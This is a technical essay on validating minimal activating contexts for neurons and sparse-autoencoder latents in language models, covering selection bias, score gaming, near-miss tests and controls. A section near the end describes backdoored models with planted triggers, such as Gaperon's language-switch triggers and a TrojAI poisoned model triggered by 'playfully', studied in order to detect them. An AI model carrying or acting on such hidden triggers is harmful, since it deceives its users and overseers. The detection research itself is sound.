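Only the winner needs a fresh measurement, so this takes little compute. Averaging over twenty new surroundings gives a standard error of 0.11, which is easily small enough to distinguish 1.0 from 2.0. The same principle applies to written explanations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say that texts used to produce an explanation should not also be used to evaluate it. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores each explanation by how well it predicts a neuron's activations on held-out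 text.

Another option is to raise the threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, because the researchers tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pass across 1,000 contexts to at most 5%, a researcher has to allow each context a chance of 1 in 20,000, which raises the threshold from 2.0 to about 2.95. Unlike a fresh measurement, this requires knowing how much the activation varies and how many contexts the search could have tried.

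*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. This check is useful here because even a neuron in an untrained network has a minimal context wherever its activation is positive, so finding one is not evidence that the neuron has learned anything.

### Restarting the search

The result of a search also depends on where it starts and on random choices along the way. Cardoso and colleagues measured this for GCG, one of the searches they compared with ADAPT. They used 50 latents from later layers of Gemma 2 2B, with extra weight on latents that had been difficult for GCG. For each latent, they ran GCG three times from a text generated by a language model and three times from a string of random tokens.

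Among runs with the same starting text, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activation was 0.20 of the latent's corpus maximum. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best of six such runs would exceed the average run by about 0.15 of that maximum. A single run could therefore easily make a latent look harder to activate than it is.

The generated text led to higher activations than the random tokens in 62% of configurations. If each latent counts as one configuration, that is 31 out of 50, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time if neither text were better. Cardoso and colleagues also used only one text of each kind, chosen as the best and worst of six starting texts in their main benchmark, which included the same 50 latents. The experiment suggests that the starting text matters, but it's weak evidence that natural text is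 generally a better start than random tokens.

Given these results, a context found by one run should be called *a* trigger, not *the* trigger. The problem may be larger than the results show, because they are based on activations and not words. For the invented "charges" neuron, one run could end at {court} and another at {guilty, fraud}, and both would score 4.0. A researcher who restarts a search should compare the words it finds as well as the scores.

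The number of restarts needed depends on how often the search reaches each trigger. If one run in three reaches a particular trigger, ten runs will all miss it less than 2% of the time. If one run in 20 reaches it, ten runs will all miss it 60% of the time, and a researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. In a deletion search, restarting means using a new random deletion order.

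Restarts make selection bias slightly worse, because every extra run tries more contexts. They are still useful for finding different triggers, each of which should then be scored in new surroundings. But restarts may miss a trigger that one kind of search can hardly reach. Graham and colleagues report that EPO often gets stuck even with random restarts, so a different kind of search may help more than further runs of the same one.

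### Is it wrong to optimise the score directly?

Researchers often judge explanations of classifiers by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two scores that Hase and colleagues used to compare searches. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why, if these scores measure the quality of an explanation, researchers don't search directly for the explanation with the best score.

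Zhou and Shah tried this on a RoBERTa model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. An explanation here is a ranking of the words in a sentence from most to least important. They measured comprehensiveness as they removed words one by one in ranked order, and sufficiency as they added words back in the same order. They averaged each score over the whole ranking, then subtracted sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get the combined score. The sentences average 19 words, and a sentence of that length has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used a beam search that builds the ranking from the top and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

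| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search on the score | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Heavy searching contributed little to this advantage. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step gave 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

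Zhou and Shah then checked whether the search had overfitted. Beam search still did best on a related score, the share of words that must be removed to change the model's decision (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). It was about level with LIME on how often removing the top-ranked word alone changes the decision (25.0% and 25.5%), and worse than LIME on a score that compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word separately. Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the rankings, so that many words swapped places. Two of beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods, but both remained the best even with heavy noise. In tests with known answers, beam search did about as well as the other methods overall.

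The conclusion that there is at most slight overfitting seems fair for this classifier. But all of the related scores are computed by deleting words and measuring the same model's response. If the model responds oddly to fragments, an explanation that benefits from this could do well on all of these scores. A separate score is more convincing if it uses a different removal rule, or ordinary texts with nothing removed.

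There is also a good argument that optimising a score directly is legitimate if the score defines what the researcher wants. For example, a researcher may want the fewest words that keep half of a neuron's activation when masks replace the other words. A search that does this with two words is better than one that needs five, and an exhaustive search finds the right answer by definition. Zhou and Shah make the same point about ranking words by the effect of removing each one. No other method can beat this ranking on a score that measures agreement with those effects.

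The argument fails if the researcher uses the score as evidence for something else, such as which words activate the neuron in ordinary text. Zhou and Shah point out that anyone can make an explanation method rank first by scoring explanations on how closely they match that method's own. Ranking first on such a score is not evidence that the method is useful.

Some scores also reward the wrong explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals. A search that maximises recall could return "animal" instead of "pet", since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. A search that maximises precision could return "dog", since every picture of a dog activates the neuron. The researchers tested 18 scores by randomly removing correct labels from a concept or adding extra ones, which should lower the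 score of a correct explanation. Only five scores passed both tests, including F1 and the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

### Raising a score without a better explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised explanation scores without improving the explanations, by exploiting the fact that texts with words removed are easy to tell apart from ordinary texts. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise it.

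A second model, placed in front of the classifier, was trained to detect whether an input is an original text, only the words in the explanation, or the text without those words. If the input is an original text, the classifier runs as usual. If it contains only the explanation's words, the system outputs full confidence in the predicted label, and if those words are missing, it outputs zero confidence in that label.

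In the paper's illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that a film review is positive, and 0.4 confident after the explanation's words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence, 0.3. Adding the detector lowers the confidence on the reduced text to 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7 even though the explanation is the same.

The table shows results on a set of film reviews, where each explanation was the top 10% of words. The combined score is the confidence with only those words minus the confidence without them, so it can't exceed 1.

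| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | With the detector | Combined score | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 on the original reviews was 92.4 in every case. Words picked at random had a much higher combined score with the detector than LIME's words had without it.

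The experiment shows how little these scores depend on the model's behaviour with ordinary text. Nobody is likely to hide such a detector in a language model to mislead people who study its neurons, but an ordinary model may inflate the scores by accident, as Hase and colleagues suspected when many of the scores got worse after training on shortened texts.

Hsia and colleagues object that people can raise these particular scores without making any real advance. They say that optimising a score within the rules shouldn't count as mere gaming, and that a good benchmark exists to inspire such efforts. Their example is ImageNet, where lowering the error required real advances in computer vision.

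Hsia and colleagues also show why a separate score has to stay out of the search. One metric uses a second model, trained on randomly masked texts, as a judge to detect explanations that merely reveal the classifier's answer. They picked the words in each review that were most typical of the label the classifier had predicted, ignoring how the classifier had used them. With ten such words, the judge was 83.7% accurate, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass the test. With direct access to the judge, a search could find a single word that produced the desired answer.

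Scores for explanations of latents can have a similar weakness. In one common test, a language model reads an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines 1,001 stored runs of this test on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random latents from GPT-2 small. Texts that activate the latent have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6, because the software marks the two kinds of text differently. A rule that only counts marks, and is given how many the non-activating texts have, reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

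The score of 0.838 means less if a rule that never reads the explanation can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score. Chen did not find that the language models were counting marks, and does not claim that published comparisons between latents are wrong.

The same work has an example of a fresh measurement. Chen found a second rule that uses only the marks in a run, without the count for non-activating texts. It scored 0.905, which could have been partly luck because Chen chose the rule after seeing the results. Chen then tested the same rule, unchanged, on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902, so selection had added very little to the first score.

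### Informative shortcuts and artefacts

A search can also raise its score in a way that nobody intended but that is still informative. Graham and colleagues found an example when testing next-word prediction rather than a latent. They used a story in which a young politician proposes a healthcare plan and economic experts find it either "sound" or "rash". The search can rewrite one sentence in the middle, and its score is how much more likely "rash" is than "sound" in the model's prediction.

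EPO was expected to write a sentence that made the plan seem hasty. It instead wrote a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. This still satisfied the score, which doesn't distinguish between the meanings of "rash".

Graham and colleagues distinguish informative shortcuts from uninformative artefacts by reading the outputs, but one could also test the difference. If "shingles" makes "rash" more likely in a new, readable sentence, such as one about the politician's aunt being ill, the search has found a real association between the two words, though this doesn't show how the model judges healthcare plans. If the effect disappears when the surrounding gibberish changes, it was an artefact of that text.

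This kind of shortcut can correct an explanation of a neuron. Suppose a neuron's top passages all describe ill-judged decisions and have "rash" as the pivot. If the neuron also activates on "rash" in a text about shingles, it probably responds to the word in either sense, so "ill-judged decisions" is the wrong description. A researcher who discarded the medical text as a trick would miss the error.

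Graham and colleagues read the results for 20 stories and found that EPO had used the second-meaning shortcut in only one. It had put the target word itself into the sentence in eight stories, and in one other it had added a conjunction to reverse the implication. For example, ending a sentence about new locks with "however" makes "vulnerable" more likely than "secure". Banning the target word would prevent the most common shortcut. But banning every unexpected solution would also remove the informative ones, so it seems better to keep unexpected solutions and test them in new sentences.

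### The corpus shapes the result

Restarts and fresh surroundings can't make up for a narrow choice of starting texts, and those texts come from whatever corpus the researcher searched.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compares the top sentences for the same units in four corpora: questions on Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. The paper uses "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence, which isn't the sense used here. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences are questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences begin with dates and describe historical events. In the novels, they describe people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

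Two people looked for a pattern in the top ten sentences for each unit and corpus they examined. Both found one in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Random directions in BERT's vector space had patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the top texts doesn't show that a unit has a special role.

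"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives several reasons for this. Each corpus covers a narrow range of language, and the four occupy largely separate regions of BERT's vector space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

A few unusual sentences can also affect the results for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Pruning that question for each of them would produce 56 contexts made from the same few words. But removing the most unusual 10% of sentences did not make the illusion disappear.

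Pruning could have shown whether activating neuron 221 requires the word "song" or only the form of the question. But deleting words could not turn a question about a song into a sentence about a battle. Replacement searches can reach text very different from where they started, although the results for GCG suggest that the starting text still has some influence on the final text.

The remedy is to repeat the search with passages from a second, quite different corpus, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend for any study of this kind. Some patterns should appear in both. In each of their four corpora, between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the activation increased. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

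If the two corpora give different triggers, the researcher should compare the triggers' activations before deciding that the neuron has two features. The second corpus may lack the text that activates the neuron most. Its top passages may then reach only a fifth of the first corpus's maximum activation, and a shortened context that keeps half of that reaches only a tenth. Setting the threshold for both corpora from the higher maximum prevents such a weak response from counting as a second trigger.

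## How can a minimal context be tested on new texts?

A minimal context comes from shortening one passage, so testing whether the same words activate the neuron elsewhere requires texts that the search has not used. Neuron to Graph's held-out scores are a partial test, because they come only from passages that already activate the neuron strongly. A fuller test would also include texts that should not activate the neuron.

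### Turning the context into a prediction

Suppose a search on the invented "charges" neuron has ended at {guilty, fraud}. Before running any tests, the researcher should write down what this predicts, for example that the activation at "charges" will reach 2.0 whenever "guilty" and "fraud" both appear among the 20 tokens before it. Otherwise, the researcher can too easily decide after a failure that the text wasn't a fair example.

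A description of a minimal context has to be precise enough that a new text could prove it wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Another description is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which makes it unclear whether the neuron should activate on "1995". Huang and colleagues therefore treat a description as a set of strings. The neuron should activate on every string in the set and on nothing else.

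The next step is to test the trigger in natural passages. It is safer to add "guilty" and "fraud" before "charges" in passages where the neuron is inactive at "charges" than to collect passages that already have both words there. Many of the collected passages will also contain "court", which activates this neuron without the other two words. Adding the words also allows each edited passage to be compared with its original. The additions have to read naturally, or they will cause a distribution shift of their own.

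Near-miss texts should each change one thing. These are invented results for the same neuron:

| Text | What changed | Activation at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| guilty of fraud charges | nothing | 4.0 |
| cleared of fraud charges | the verdict | 0.5 |
| guilty of parking charges | the offence | 0.5 |
| guilty of fraud claims | the pivot | 0.2 |
| accused of fraud charges | the stage of the case | 3.0 |

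The last row counts against the prediction, because "accused" can replace "guilty".

The researcher measures all of these activations at the pivot. If they instead used the highest activation anywhere in the text, a near-miss such as "guilty of fraud claims" would fail the test whenever "court charges" appeared earlier in the passage.

The last comparison is with random contexts of the same length. The researcher picks 20 random pairs of words from the original passage and adds each pair to the same new passages. If "guilty" and "fraud" activate the neuron in 150 of 200 passages and a typical random pair does so in 130, the two words explain very little. If they activate it in more passages than every one of the 20 random pairs, the chance of that result by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this rule for random controls in general and notes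 that 20 are enough to get below 5%.

### DAFI's input score

Liu and colleagues combine triggers and near-misses in a single number, the input score. In DAFI, their agent for explaining latents, a language model reads an explanation and writes texts that should activate the latent, along with similar texts that should not. If A is the share of predicted triggers that activate the latent and B is the share of near-misses that leave it at or below the threshold, then

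input score = 2AB / (A + B)

This is the harmonic mean of the two rates. Suppose a researcher tests 200 texts of each kind on a neuron, and 150 triggers activate it while 120 near-misses do not. Then A is 0.75, B is 0.60, and the score is 0.90 / 1.35, or about 0.67. An explanation so broad that it fits every text would have A = 1 and B = 0, so its score would be 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

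An explanation needs at least 0.8 on both rates to pass, so this one fails. With 200 texts of each kind, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for A and 7 for B. The true value of A could just about be 0.8, but that of B almost certainly isn't.

The 50 triggers that failed to activate the neuron need to be read one by one. DAFI's rule is to suspect that the test texts don't really contain the proposed trigger, and to narrow the explanation to the tokens that worked. With a minimal context, failures can have other causes. If most failures have more than ten tokens between "fraud" and "charges", the neuron probably depends on distance. If most contain "not", the new passages have a word that cancels the trigger and that the original passage lacked. If the failures have nothing in common, the cause may be selection bias.

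For the 80 near-misses that activated the neuron, DAFI's rule is to add exclusions to the explanation and write harder near-misses. But if most of the 80 contain "accused" or "convicted", it makes more sense to widen the explanation to include those words. If near-misses of every kind activate the neuron, any word before "charges" may be enough, because it keeps the pivot out of the first position.

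The score also depends on how close the near-misses are. If the researcher had used sentences about ripe bananas, B would have been close to 1 and the score about 0.86, even with the same neuron and explanation. Liu and colleagues also compute a new activation threshold for each explanation, so two explanations of the same latent may be tested against different thresholds. For a minimal context, the retention threshold is a natural choice because the researcher has already set it.

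On 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's revisions raised A from 86.6% to 94.1% and B from 80.2% to 92.6%. Before revision, B was 93.6% in layer 0 but 73.6% in layer 24, so the first explanations of late-layer latents were more often too broad. Some of the improvement may be selection bias, because the agent can use this same score to revise an explanation up to ten times, and the reported figures come from the round it selects.

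### SAGE

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that writes its own test texts. The agent proposes four explanations based on a latent's ten strongest corpus examples. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence. Because it tests several explanations in parallel, it can end with more than one for a latent that has unrelated triggers.

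SAGE corrected some descriptions on Neuronpedia by testing near-misses. One latent in Qwen3-4B was described as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". Neither "won't" nor "don't" activated it, so SAGE narrowed the explanation to "can't". A Gemma latent that responds to locks in program code didn't activate on "He turned the lock on the door." Another Qwen latent responds to "hamstring", "Darmstadt" and "Armstrong" but not to "hamster", "Amsterdam" or "Ingolstadt", a pattern that would be hard to infer from the meaning of the passages.

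Han and colleagues score an explanation by having a language model write sentences from it and counting those that reach at least half of the latent's highest activation in the ten examples. They tested 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in each of three models. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, 67% of the sentences written from SAGE's explanations succeeded, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, the figures were 23% and 12%. Most sentences written from SAGE's explanations failed in that layer, even though the explanations had been through several rounds of testing.

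This score uses the highest activation anywhere in the sentence, which is reasonable for a general explanation but not for a claim about a particular pivot. It also includes no near-misses, so a narrow explanation can score well while missing most of what activates the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same measure and adds the gap between average activations on high-activating and low-activating samples, which keeps some information about activation strength.

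Liu and colleagues scored SAGE's explanations of 100 Gemma latents at 84.6% on A and 72.8% on B, compared with 91.6% and 91.2% for DAFI. The comparison favours DAFI because DAFI revises its explanations to improve these two rates and SAGE doesn't.

### Starting from the neuron's own activations

A person or a language model has to think up near-misses, so they can't reveal a trigger that nobody thought of. Huang and colleagues tested a neuron's description in the usual way, by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them.

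They did this for 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in the original project. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. One neuron, supposedly for reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about a doorknob. Any activation above zero counted, so these figures include weak responses that would fall below a retention threshold of one half.

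The descriptions had scored well because the original test used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

As a control, Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, which gave an average F1 of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. When they trained a small classifier on 16 neurons at once, F1 was 0.73 for the neurons whose descriptions best matched and 0.69 for random neurons. A researcher who fits anything to the activations of a group of neurons therefore needs to compare it with a random group, which can do nearly as well.

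### Does the model use the neuron?

Even a perfect near-miss score measures only what activates the neuron. To find out whether the neuron affects the output, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between texts. The researcher records the neuron's activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then substitutes it for the neuron's own activation while the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

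They ran such swaps on groups of neurons, for tasks such as converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose measured activations tracked the relevant words had far more effect. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of these produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's answer on any task.

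Pruning also relies on measurement, so the contrast between descriptions and measured activations is mildly encouraging for it. But a minimal context can be right even if swapping the neuron has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other pathways in a network can compensate for a part that researchers remove. For example, the "charges" neuron could respond to "guilty" and "fraud" exactly as predicted while a dozen other neurons carry the same information.

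### Planted triggers

With an ordinary neuron, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a search that misses half of the trigger may go unnoticed. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around this for text classifiers by planting the answer. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real training examples, and set the labels according to a rule. There were three kinds of rule:

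- **Single token:** one token decides the label.
- **Token in context:** that token decides the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens decide the label by the order in which they appear.

For the rules with two tokens, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so the classifier had to learn that one token alone wasn't enough. To check that the classifiers had learned the rule, they used test texts where the label could be predicted only from the rule. Classifiers trained with planted examples were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained without them were 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

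A method passes the test if it ranks the planted tokens above all others. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each of three methods ranked at the top for BERT, on short film reviews (SST-2) and on reviews about ten times longer (IMDB).

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
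| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times word vector | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

LIME finds single tokens almost perfectly but misses many tokens in pairs, so a test with only one-word triggers would have overstated its accuracy. The ranking of methods also depends on the model. For an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, gradient size found only about half of the planted tokens in pairs, while the method in the bottom row found all the single-token shortcuts.

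LIME also worked better in most settings when it replaced removed words with an "unknown word" token rather than a mask. Deleting the words was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers' training data for the task contained unknown words but no masks. This is another sign that the best removal rule depends on the model's training.

The same test could apply to a deletion search, which should return exactly the planted tokens. The test is harder to use for neurons and latents, because planting a trigger ensures that the model's output depends on the trigger but doesn't determine which neuron or latent will respond to it.

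*LLM Forensics* (2026) addresses this with the Gaperon models, which have planted triggers that make them switch to another language. It trains sparse autoencoders on two of these models and looks for latents that separate texts with a trigger from control texts. It then tests whether boosting a latent causes the switch without the trigger, and whether removing latents prevents it. The effect of removal is

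drop = max(0, r_SAE − r_ablated)

where r_SAE is how often the model switches language when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its internal vector, and r_ablated is how often it still does after the latents are also gone. Starting from the reconstruction matters because the autoencoder's errors can disrupt the switch by themselves.

Testing a control word as well can prevent a false discovery. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test with the planted trigger "playfully" and the harmless word "talkative", which is about equally common. In several layers of the poisoned model, texts with and without the trigger shared fewer active latents than in a clean model. The same drop appeared between entirely harmless texts, so the trigger didn't cause it and it wasn't evidence of a latent for the trigger.

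*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses no language model in one of its tests. The test uses synthetic vectors built from 16,384 known features, so researchers can check which feature each latent has learned. But the test contains no text, so it can't show whether a shortened text is right.

### The same test on an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder, then scored the explanations with the marked-token test described earlier.

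In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector. This suggests that the random copies did well because they still give each token the same starting vector every time. A latent can therefore respond reliably to "charges" without any training, and "activates on the word charges" is then a correct explanation.

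Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens each latent responds to. They measured the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random copies, because most of their latents responded to one or a few tokens. But high entropy doesn't prove that a latent is abstract, since the control with fresh random vectors also had high entropy.

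If a minimal context scores 0.67 on a near-miss test and contexts from an untrained copy typically score 0.65, the score is no evidence that training produced the neuron's response. The context may still be correct, since the neuron may respond to "guilty" and "fraud" just as described. The similar scores also don't show that trained and untrained models contain the same things, a conclusion that Heap and colleagues explicitly reject for autoencoders.

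A neuron in a trained model has no counterpart in a random copy, so the comparison should run the whole search and test on many neurons in each model. Comparing the trained model with a copy that keeps its token vectors and randomises everything else shows what the trained layers have added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

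Méloux and colleagues (2025) warn that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Cardoso and colleagues cite this warning and argue that searching for an activating text avoids the problem, because the text causes the activation. The search does avoid accidental associations in a corpus, but it can still produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, because their neurons also have texts that activate them.

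### What a report should state

Another researcher should be able to repeat both the search and the test. For the invented "charges" neuron, a full report might contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and unit | model, checkpoint and tokenizer; layer 4, neuron 512 |
| Source | corpus, exact passage, position of the pivot |
| Threshold | 4.0 at "charges" in the full text; t = 0.5, so 2.0 |
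| Removal rule | words cut out, start marker kept; masks gave the same contexts |
| Search | one-pass deletion in ten random orders, 40 model runs |
| Contexts found | {court} in seven orders, {guilty, fraud} in three |
| Prediction | for {guilty, fraud}: at least 2.0 at "charges" if both words are among the previous 20 tokens |
| New texts | 200 triggers and 200 near-misses, with who or what wrote them |
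| Results at the pivot | 150 triggers activate, 120 near-misses stay silent |
| Random contexts | 20 random pairs in the same 200 passages; the best activates the neuron in 31 |
| Untrained copy | same search and test on 100 neurons, with all their scores |

The report should list every context the search found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one. The report should also give the number of runs, because a reader can't judge selection bias without it.

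The two counts are more useful than the input score because different pairs of rates can give the same score. A score of 0.67 can come from rates of 0.75 and 0.60, or from 1.00 and 0.50, and an explanation with the second pair is too broad. The test texts should be public too, so that readers can judge how near the near-misses were. Publishing them as token numbers as well as words is best, because "charges" with and without a space before it are often different tokens, and the neuron may respond to only one of them.
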